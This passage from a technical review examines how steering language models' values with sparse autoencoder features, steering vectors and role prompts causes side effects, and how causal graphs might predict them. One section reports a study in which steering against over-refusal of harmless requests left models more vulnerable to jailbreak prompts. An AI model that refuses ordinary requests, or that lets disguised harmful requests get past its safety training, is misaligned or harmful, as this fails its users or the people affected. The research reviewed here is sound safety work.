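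How far this carries over to values is uncertain. Kang and colleagues steered about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2B's 18 layers and three-quarters of the way through Llama3-8B's 32. In Gemma-2, output features become common at around those depths. But the output score checks for particular words, and values can be expressed in many different words. A feature that makes a model write "success" more often may not make it advise people to pursue success. The score also doesn't measure side effects, so those need a separate test.

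SAEs with more interpretable features are only slightly more likely to steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs would also steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

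### When a label names a context

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They may then steer with it once, at a typical strength, to confirm the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that steering at a second strength can give a different result.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It is most active when the model writes things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at five steering strengths, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

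| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature lowered the share of disclaimers to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature caused disclaimers, raising it should have produced more of them, or at least no fewer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the situation in which the feature is normally active, not the effect of steering with it.

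However, at +500 only 12 of Qwen's 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Lowering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, with almost nine in ten answers free of heavy repetition. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the feature's label would suggest. But all 36 answers also used a collective "we", up from 5.6% before steering, which the label gave no reason to expect.

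Such switches may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in the Qwen model by a rule they had fixed in advance, and found no other switch that left the text coherent. This is weak evidence of rarity, because steering usually damaged the Qwen model's writing before it changed the style. Still, the example is a reason to try several strengths before relying on a feature. Kang and colleagues tried only one multiplier, so feature 1312 might affect Achievement differently at 20-fold or 500-fold.

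A feature's effect can also depend on the surrounding text. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and measured how each removal changed the scores of possible next tokens. Some features helped the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in, while others helped it perform operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

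Removing a copying feature had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to be copied differs each time. Removing a factual feature had more orderly effects, but they usually spread over several directions. Few features of either kind had one consistent effect, so a feature can be easy to interpret and matter to the output without being a dependable control. Hoang and colleagues did not study human values, but something similar might explain why some of Kang and colleagues' features raised a value for one role and lowered it for another.

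### Steering with many features at once

If a single feature is an unreliable control, researchers can combine several. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) introduced Sparse Activation Steering and tested it on Gemma 2 models. The method starts with pairs of prompts in which one shows a given behaviour and the other does not. The SAE turns each prompt into a list of feature activations, and comparing the lists isolates the features specific to the behaviour. The method then strengthens or suppresses these features together.

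For example, suppose four features have average activations of (6, 3, 0, 5) on texts that favour Achievement and (1, 3, 4, 5) on texts that do not. Subtracting the second set from the first gives (5, 0, −4, 0). The second and fourth features, which might represent grammar or topic, cancel out. Adding this difference to the model's own activations raises the first feature and lowers the third.

This resembles an ordinary steering vector, which is also a difference between two averages. Because the decoder only adds up weighted directions, decoding the whole list of differences gives the ordinary vector, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. Any gain in precision must therefore come from leaving out or reweighting some of the differences.

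Later methods make that selection explicit. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) subtracts each feature's average activation on neutral text from its average on text that shows the behaviour. It then builds a direction from only the features with the largest differences, so the direction should carry fewer unrelated attributes. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the ordinary vector but first amplifies the features that best separate positive from negative examples, which improved steering success by 4–16% on six difficult concepts.

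The evidence most closely related to values comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026). They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed an ordinary steering vector from about 200 short scenarios that violate it and a similar number that only break a social convention. They then picked the ten SAE features whose directions were most similar to that vector, scaled those directions to equal length and added them to make a single vector.

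They compared the two kinds of direction on a moral questionnaire, limiting the steering strength to 20% of the residual stream's typical length. In 17 of 20 comparisons, covering five moral foundations in each of four models, the ten features moved the target score at least as much as the ordinary vector did at the same relative strength. The features helped most where the vector was weak. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the authority vector had less than a fifth of the care vector's effect, while the authority features produced a clear response.

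The features could steer values even without clear labels. GPT-5.1 labelled each feature from the passages that activated it most in a sample of 50,000 web documents, and was instructed to name a foundation only on strong evidence. Some care features tracked physical suffering and others emotional distress, but no feature received a confident loyalty label. Yu and colleagues suspect that the sample held too few relevant passages. Their ten loyalty features still steered loyalty, because they had been chosen by direction, not by label.

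A larger effect on the target does not imply greater precision, however. Yu and colleagues chose the layer for both methods by how much steering changed the questionnaire answers, which makes both look better. Steering with the features also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the MMLU knowledge test by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary vector. Some foundations may be hard to move separately with either method, since loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14 models where the researchers measured the distance.

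They also found effects on Schwartz's values. They used ordinary steering vectors to push 14 models away from authority and towards care. In theory, this should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The change was in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 comparisons, which covered these four values and the two broader groups they belong to.

Suppressing several features at once can damage a model's output even when suppressing one of them does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features in Qwen3-1.7B, including the disclaimer feature, that pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Suppressing only the top-ranked feature, at a strength of −500, left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at that strength sometimes left only the outline of a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients.

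The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the stream about as far in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 answers, though it damaged the text in other ways. In Gemma-2-2B, the trouble came from raising features. Raising three together broke 58.3% of the answers to ordinary tasks, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%. Raising one of the three alone at the same strength broke none.

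## How are side effects detected, before and after steering?

The basic procedure is to score a model on every value, steer it, and score every value again. Any change outside the target value may be a side effect. A single overall score can hide changes that matter. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts and scored the results on several attributes, such as reading difficulty. The models made unrequested changes, which remained a problem even with better prompts or further training.

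### Separating a change from noise

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a yes on one run and a no on the next without any steering. Kang and colleagues do not account for this. They count a value as changed if its average differs at all from the baseline, even though each test role answers only about six questions per value.

Suppose a model favours a value in three of its six answers and goes against it in the other three, and each answer has a 10% chance of reversing on a second run. The average score stays the same if no answer reverses or if equal numbers reverse in each direction, which happens 59% of the time. The other 41% of the time, the score changes even without steering. Across the 16 values other than the target, that would produce six or seven apparent side effects on average.

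Asking more questions makes the problem worse. With 20 questions, again split evenly, an unsteered score would differ on the second run 69% of the time. The typical difference would be smaller, but in a count of any change, small and large differences count the same.

The 10% is an invented figure, and the real noise may be lower. Researchers can measure the noise by running the unsteered model twice and comparing its scores, then count only larger changes as side effects. Without this check, they probably overestimate the share of values that change, for both role prompts and features.

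### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much fuller test on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a fixed list of 67 behaviours. A few resemble values, such as empathy, but most describe how an assistant responds, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies or refusing borderline requests. They steered with steering vectors, not SAE features, so their results apply to SAE features only by analogy.

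Each steering vector was built from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the target behaviour and the other suppressing it. Only vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour were kept, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The effects of these vectors were measured on all 67 behaviours, including those that could not be reliably steered.

Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts to give a wide range of behaviours a chance to appear, ranging from vague requests ("Book me a flight") to coding problems, angry complaints and potentially harmful questions. For each vector and prompt, the model wrote four answers at each of five steering strengths, within a range that kept the text coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

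To find the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j*, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt *p* and averaged the slopes over all *P* = 96 prompts:

$$\hat{\beta}_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2} \qquad\qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \hat{\beta}_{ijp}$$

Here α is the steering strength, $\bar{\alpha}$ its average, and $s_{jp}$ the score for behaviour *j*. The numbers $M_{ij}$ make up the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For example, if the score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −0.02 to +0.02, the slope is 10. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 0.04, gives the total change of 0.4. This is the change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification, so going from no steering to full strength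 in either direction would have about half the effect.

A slope can miss an effect that reverses. In an extreme case, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature, disclaimers almost disappeared at both ends of the range, but a straight line through the five percentages falls by only 18 points from one end to the other. Ong and colleagues found some curvature in their own data, mostly slight.

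### Testing thousands of pairs

The next step is to ask whether a slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Ong and colleagues divide the average slope by its standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{ij} = \frac{\text{SD}_{ij}}{\sqrt{P}} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{M_{ij}}{\text{SE}_{ij}}$$

Here $\text{SD}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. If the slopes average 10 with a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is about 4.1 and *t* is about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a *t* at least that far from zero about 2% of the time.

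Passing a 5% significance threshold would be decent evidence of a side effect for one pair, but the study tested more than 3,000 pairs per model. Even if steering had no side effects, that threshold would flag over 150 pairs. The study therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the reported effects.

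Steering in random directions tested whether any disturbance of the model would produce similar changes. It moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, whereas the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. This control was small, covering six combinations with one random seed. The effects also ranked similarly on two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which supports the measurements.

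The judge is a weaker part of the method. A second model from another family largely agreed with it, but the human check relied on one of the researchers, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. The judge's ranking matched the corrected ratings well enough to meet the researchers' own standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### One pattern behind many side effects

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
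|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these effects | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, but the number varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

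A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, scores for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise while scores for brief, punchy answers fall. Most rows roughly follow it, though its strength varies and it is sometimes reversed. Many of the side effects are therefore different measurements of the same change in how much the model elaborates.

This pattern doesn't account for all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones stay largely the same when it is removed. Length explains at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern is not simply the result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores. The strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered text explains only about 9 or 10%, so overlapping definitions are not the source either.

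If value steering works similarly, a rise in several values at once could reflect a general change in how the model answers. Ong and colleagues did not test this on a values questionnaire.

### Why similarity is a poor guide

Steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first, so the cosine similarity between their vectors, which is the same in both directions, can't fully predict side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Nearly all of these reversals appeared in both halves of a random split of the prompts.

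A symmetric measure cannot correctly predict both effects when steering with vector *A* affects value *B* differently from how steering with *B* affects *A*. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same in either order, so it gives one prediction for both effects. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, that prediction has the wrong sign for at least one of them. The cosine rule for Schwartz's circle has the same limitation. A value causal graph can at least represent the difference, because its arrows are directed.

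Asymmetry is only part of the explanation. Most mutually significant pairs share a sign, and a good symmetric measure could predict those, but the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in behaviours held out from the fit. The best measure also differed between models, so one would need to measure the side effects first to know which to use.

Low similarity between a steering vector and the direction for refusal, which researchers sometimes treat as reassuring, also fails as a safety check. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

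### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs only the steering vector and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with their scores. From these they learn two things. A *probe* for each behaviour is a direction that detects it in the residual stream, four or five layers after the point of steering. A linear map, *W*, estimates how the stream changes between the two layers. The forecast for the effect of *i* on *j* is

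$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $r_j$ is the probe, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In words, the formula carries the steering forward through the layers and checks whether it looks like more or less of behaviour *j*.

Each behaviour has both a vector and a probe, so the predicted effect of steering *A* on *B* can differ from that of steering *B* on *A*. For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and *W* leaves them unchanged. If behaviour *A* has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.3), and behaviour *B* has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.4, 1), then steering *A* should change *B* by +0.4, and steering *B* should change *A* by −0.3.

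| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| The same, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Direction correct in the top tenth of predictions, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| The same, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |

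The correlations are for steered behaviours whose side effects were not used to build the forecast. The forecast ranks these side effects better than cosine similarity does, but far less well than the measurements would allow. For the largest tenth of its predictions, it correctly predicts whether the behaviour will rise or fall 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity does almost as well on direction, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

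The forecast is less useful for predicting the size of side effects. How much a behaviour changes depends mainly on the behaviour itself, and its average response to other steering vectors is a better guide to the largest effects. The top tenth of the forecast's predictions included only about a fifth of the largest actual effects. The forecast can therefore suggest which behaviours to test first, but the others still need testing. An SAE feature's direction could replace $v_i$ in the formula, though Ong and colleagues did not try this.

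### Side effects nobody listed

Even a list of 67 behaviours will leave something out. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for differences instead. It reads about 20 pairs of answers from the original and altered models and proposes a description of how they differ. A second language model then uses this description to judge which model wrote each new answer. The difference counts as real if the second model does better than chance, after the same correction for many tests that Ong and colleagues used.

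Pope and colleagues first tried the method on 36 personas introduced by prompt. It identified the persona in every run, even from questions about other traits. They then edited the weights of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to change ten facts, including one about the capital of Albania. The model's scores on yes-or-no questions about personality and values hardly changed. In free text, however, it kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception.

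Value orientations also come from yes-or-no answers, and two models may both say yes while giving quite different advice. But free text can also miss differences if the prompts are unsuitable. For a model that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, Pope and colleagues found no differences with 135 groups of personality prompts, but about ten with 50 groups of prompts from a dataset for studying bias in open-ended text. They did not apply the method to steering with features or vectors.

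### Do questionnaire scores carry over to ordinary answers?

Side effects that appear on a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what users will see. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire scores with the probabilities that models give to ready-made answers to everyday questions. They tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, using the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

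The everyday questions came from conversations with chatbots and from advice columns and forums. There were 104 of them, each with five possible answers. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each answer was to their own thinking and had also filled in a values questionnaire. An answer counts as expressing Achievement, for example, if people who scored high on Achievement tended to identify with it. A model's score for value *c* is then

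$$G_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{q=1}^{n_c} L_{c,q}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of questions with at least one answer expressing the value. For each such question $q$, $L_{c,q}$ is the average log probability that the model gives to those answers. The score is higher when the model is more likely to write such answers.

The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from answer probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. The gap remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for answer length. The everyday answers are still related to the questionnaires, since people's questionnaire scores helped predict which answers they would identify with.

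Part of the reason seems to be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. Models could usually identify which value or trait an item was about, but rarely could for the everyday answers. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to be less obvious, models answered related items less consistently. The drop was clear for a personality questionnaire and less certain for the values questionnaire. A model may therefore appear to have a stable value partly because it identifies the topic and answers to match.

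Their persona test is the most relevant to role prompts. They told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or older person, someone on the left or right, or someone with or without a university education. They then compared the changes in the ten values with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. The table shows cosine similarities, where 1 means the model's values changed in the same pattern as the differences between groups of people, and 0 means no relation.

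| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
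| **Mean** | **0.60** | **0.47** | **−0.03** |

On the questionnaires, most personas shifted the models' values roughly as one would expect from people. The answer probabilities showed no such relation on average. The personas did change these probabilities, but the direction of the change matched the human data for only 40 of 80 combinations of persona and value, the number expected by chance.

A role like Molly Lopez's may raise the model's Achievement score on a questionnaire without making it favour achievement when it gives advice. Similarly, a drop in Empathy might appear only on the questionnaire, and other side effects might appear only in everyday advice.

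The test is limited because it scores fixed answers instead of what a model would write freely, and its personas are broad demographic groups without a name, job or personality type. It also doesn't cover steering inside the model, where some evidence suggests that effects do carry over. For example, Han and colleagues' steering vectors also worked in free text and text-based games. Kang and colleagues' questions may also suffer less from the problem because they ask for advice, but the topic of items like "Should I hang around doing nothing?" is still fairly obvious.

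### Testing under less friendly conditions

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) define *specificity* as how well steering avoids changing anything but its target, and test it in three ways. *General specificity* covers fluency and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. *Control specificity* covers behaviour closely related to the target, where side effects are most likely. *Robust specificity* covers whether that related behaviour holds when the inputs change, for instance when a user tries to trick the model. For a model steered towards Achievement, one might check its arithmetic, then its Empathy, then its Empathy when a user argues that other people's feelings don't matter.

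Goyal and Daumé's main example is a model that refuses too much, such as one that won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The aim is to make it answer harmless requests like this while still refusing harmful ones. They tried five steering methods on four models, and included examples of proper refusals when they built the steering directions. For the robustness test, they put 25 known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, in front of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the results for ordinary steering vectors, before and after steering. Higher scores are better throughout.

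| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

With jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. The first two columns don't show this drop, and on their own they suggest that steering worked with few side effects. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, with one method on Qwen as the main exception.

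Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model. In Qwen, the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests affects both. They found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on the text supplied with a question over what the models had learned in training, which also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text. They did not test SAE features because earlier work had found them less effective, so it is still unknown whether steering with those features would have milder side effects.

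Steering can also improve its target score for the wrong reason. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from social stereotypes. This suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models with only their initial training, but in models trained further it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate bias scores did not show the difference.

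For example, suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are stereotyped, 30 are irrelevant and 30 are acceptable, and the score is the share of acceptable answers. Turning 20 stereotyped answers into acceptable ones raises the score from 30% to 50%. Turning 20 irrelevant answers into acceptable ones raises it by the same amount but leaves all 40 stereotyped answers unchanged. Counting each kind of answer separately would reveal the difference.

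Raedler and colleagues suspect that further training compresses a model's internal representations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more and become harder to steer separately. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT have both had such training.

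## Can a map of how values are related predict the side effects?

A forecast like the one Ong and colleagues built needs a steering vector and more than a thousand scored answers. A map of how values are related would be easier to use. Someone planning to raise Achievement would look up which values are connected to it and expect those to change. The two candidates for such a map are the value causal graph that Kang and colleagues infer from a model's own answers and Schwartz's circle, which comes from research on people.

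### How the Peter-Clark algorithm finds arrows

If roles that score high on Achievement also tend to score high on Resilience, Achievement might raise Resilience, Resilience might raise Achievement, or something else might raise both. The Peter-Clark algorithm is meant to distinguish these cases using only the correlations among a set of variables. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) presents such methods as a substitute for experiments that are difficult or impossible to run.

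Three of the 17 values are enough to show how it works: Achievement (*A*), Resilience (*R*) and Positive coping (*P*), which means dealing with difficulties constructively. This example uses invented correlations of 0.6 between Achievement and Resilience, 0.5 between Resilience and Positive coping, and 0.3 between Achievement and Positive coping.

The algorithm starts with a link between every pair. It then checks whether two values are still related among roles that have the same score on the third. The partial correlation measures this:

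$$r_{AP\cdot R} = \frac{r_{AP} - r_{AR}\,r_{RP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AR}^2)(1-r_{RP}^2)}}$$

For Achievement and Positive coping, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. Their correlation disappears when Resilience is held fixed, so the algorithm removes the link between them. The partial correlation is 0.54 for Achievement and Resilience and 0.42 for Resilience and Positive coping, so the algorithm keeps those links. With 17 values, the algorithm repeats the check while holding two values fixed at once, then three, and so on.

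This leaves a line through Resilience, without arrows. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) describes three patterns that could produce such a line. In a chain, the effect passes through the middle value (*A* → *R* → *P*, or the reverse). In a fork, the middle value causes the other two (*A* ← *R* → *P*). In a collider, the outer two both cause the middle one (*A* → *R* ← *P*).

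Only the collider produces a distinctive pattern of correlations. If Achievement and Positive coping each raised Resilience but were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be 0, and the algorithm would remove their link without holding any other value constant. Holding Resilience constant would then create a correlation of −0.43 between them. Among equally resilient roles, those with little Achievement would tend to have more Positive coping, because something else had to raise their Resilience. The algorithm therefore points both arrows to the middle value if it could remove the link between the outer two values without holding the middle one constant, a rule given in *Improving Accuracy and Scalability of the PC Algorithm by Maximizing P-value* (2016).

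In the original example, the algorithm had to hold Resilience fixed, so there is no collider. Both chains and the fork fit the data equally well, so the algorithm can't choose between them unless links to other values determine which way the arrows point. Every arrow it draws depends, directly or indirectly, on a collider in the data.

### The data behind the graph

Kang and colleagues ran the algorithm once per model on 2,525 sets of value orientations, one for each combination of 101 roles and 25 features. To limit the influence of any one question, they used a random 40% of the available questions for each set. For a value with 21 questions, about 15 were available for building the graph, so each score averages about six answers.

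No correlation in real data is exactly 0, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to cut a link. Kang and colleagues used Fisher's Z-test at the 0.05 level, which keeps a link if

$$\sqrt{n-k-3}\;\left|\,\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\,\right| > 1.96$$

where *n* is the number of rows, *k* the number of fixed values and *r* the partial correlation. With 2,525 rows, any partial correlation above about 0.04 passes. A correlation that small accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in a score, so the graph can contain links far too weak to matter to anyone steering a model.

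The threshold also assumes that the rows are independent, which *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists among the algorithm's assumptions. Here every role appears in 25 rows and every feature in 101, so the rows probably aren't independent. If the 2,525 rows held only as much information as 101 independent ones, a link would need a correlation of about 0.20 to pass. The right threshold is probably between the current one and 0.20.

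Noisy scores are also a problem because holding a noisy score constant doesn't fully hold constant the value it measures. Suppose half the variation in the Resilience scores is noise. The correlations with Resilience shrink to 0.42 and 0.35, and the partial correlation between Achievement and Positive coping rises from 0 to 0.18. The algorithm would then keep a link it should have cut. Each score is based on about six answers, so the scores are probably quite noisy.

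A smaller concern is that Fisher's test suits normally distributed variables, as *Statistical perspective on functional and causal neural connectomics* notes, but an average of six answers scored −1, 0 or +1 can take only 13 values.

### Expected and unexpected changes

Kang and colleagues tested the graph on the 25 roles and the 30% of questions they had set aside. For each value, the graph divides the other 16 into successors, which are the values you can reach by following arrows from it, and the rest. If the graph is good, steering a value should change its successors more often than the others.

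The test doesn't involve deliberately steering a chosen value. Any role that gives Achievement a different score from the baseline role counts as having steered Achievement, and the same goes for features. Write $S_v$ for the set of roles (or features) that changed value *v*, $s_m$ for the scores under role or feature *m*, and $s_0$ for the baseline scores. The share of these cases in which another value *v′* changed too is

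$$c(v', v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{m \in S_v} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s_m(v') \neq s_0(v')\,\right]$$

where the bold **1** counts 1 if the two scores differ and 0 if they are equal. Averaging *c* over the successors of *v* gives the rate of expected change, and averaging it over the other values gives the rate of unexpected change:

$$E_v = \frac{1}{|\text{suc}(v)|}\sum_{v' \in \text{suc}(v)} c(v', v) \qquad\qquad U_v = \frac{1}{|\text{nsuc}(v)|}\sum_{v' \in \text{nsuc}(v)} c(v', v)$$

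For example, suppose ten roles change Achievement. If Resilience is a successor of Achievement and changes under seven of them, it contributes 0.7 to the expected rate. If Aesthetic is not a successor and changes under five, it contributes 0.5 to the unexpected rate.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues scored a reference graph that GPT-4o generated from Schwartz's theory. The gap in the table is the expected rate minus the unexpected rate.

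| | Learned graph: expected | Unexpected | Gap | GPT-4o's graph: expected | Unexpected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | +0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | +0.06 | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Llama, SAE features | 0.74 | 0.46 | +0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The learned graph has a positive gap in all four rows, so it contains some information about which values change together. GPT-4o's graph has a negative gap in all four rows, meaning that the values it marks as effects changed less often than the ones it doesn't.

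How much the learned graph would help in practice depends on the model and the steering method. Both graphs sort the same changes into two groups, so the overall rate of change should lie roughly between the two groups' rates for either graph. For Gemma with role prompts, that puts it between 0.56 and 0.60. If someone learned that a value is a successor, its estimated chance of changing would rise from about 0.58 to 0.69. For Llama with features, the estimate would rise from about 0.52 to 0.74, which is a useful difference. For Gemma with features, it would rise from about 0.52 to 0.57, which would hardly affect a decision about which values to check.

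The smaller gaps could also be partly chance. Each comparison uses at most 25 roles or 25 features per value, and a rate near one half from 25 independent trials has a standard error of 0.10. Averaging over many pairs of values reduces this error, but by less than if the pairs were independent, because they all share the same roles or features. The test roles and questions were new, but the 25 features were the same ones that produced the data for the graph, so the results don't show how well the graph would work for a new feature.

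The test also doesn't check the direction of a change. An arrow from Achievement to Empathy gets the same credit whether Empathy rises or falls, although the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

Kang and colleagues offer reasons for both kinds of error. A successor may stay the same because steering also acts on other values whose effects cancel out, or because an effect weakens over several steps. Values that are not successors may change because a role prompt or feature acts on several values directly. By their count, role prompts do this more than features.

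### Could the gap arise without causation?

Some values change more easily than others, and this alone could produce a positive gap. Suppose Achievement affects no other value, but Resilience changes under 80% of roles and Aesthetic under 30%. A graph with a single arrow, from Achievement to Resilience, would still score 0.8 for expected change and 0.3 for unexpected change. This is a realistic worry because Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour being measured. Kang and colleagues compare the graph only with other graphs. A fair test would compare it with a list of the most changeable values, using the same list for every target. The same problem could explain GPT-4o's negative gaps, if its arrows point to values that rarely change.

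The algorithm also assumes that no hidden common cause affects two of the values, an assumption Zhu and colleagues call sufficiency. They warn that it is hard to satisfy in psychology, where researchers can seldom measure every relevant variable. Kang and colleagues' experiment violates it, because the scores vary because the roles and features do, and neither appears in the graph. If making Molly Lopez an energy manager raises both Achievement and Economic, her job is a common cause of the two, and an arrow between them would be a mistake. Kang and colleagues describe the same situation when they explain the unexpected changes by saying that steering acts directly on several values.

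There are other plausible common causes:

- **A tendency to say yes.** The agreement labels cancel this out only if a value has equal numbers of questions where yes counts for it and against it. Suppose steering turns one answer in ten from no to yes. A value for which 15 of 20 questions favour a yes would rise by 0.1, a value for which only five do would fall by 0.1, and the two would look as if they were in conflict.
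- **Shared wording.** The questions come from questionnaires that cover overlapping ground. If Resilience and Positive coping both include a question about staying calm after a setback, a role that changes that answer will move both scores, whether or not one value influences the other. Using new questions for the test doesn't remove this problem if they overlap in the same way.
- **General changes in how the model answers**, such as the added compliance that Han and colleagues found under value prompts.

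These would still produce links that predict which values change together. That may be enough for someone who only wants a forecast and steers with similar roles and features. But the links could mislead someone who relies on the direction of the arrows, for instance by steering Resilience to raise Positive coping. If a shared cause produced the link, Positive coping might not change.

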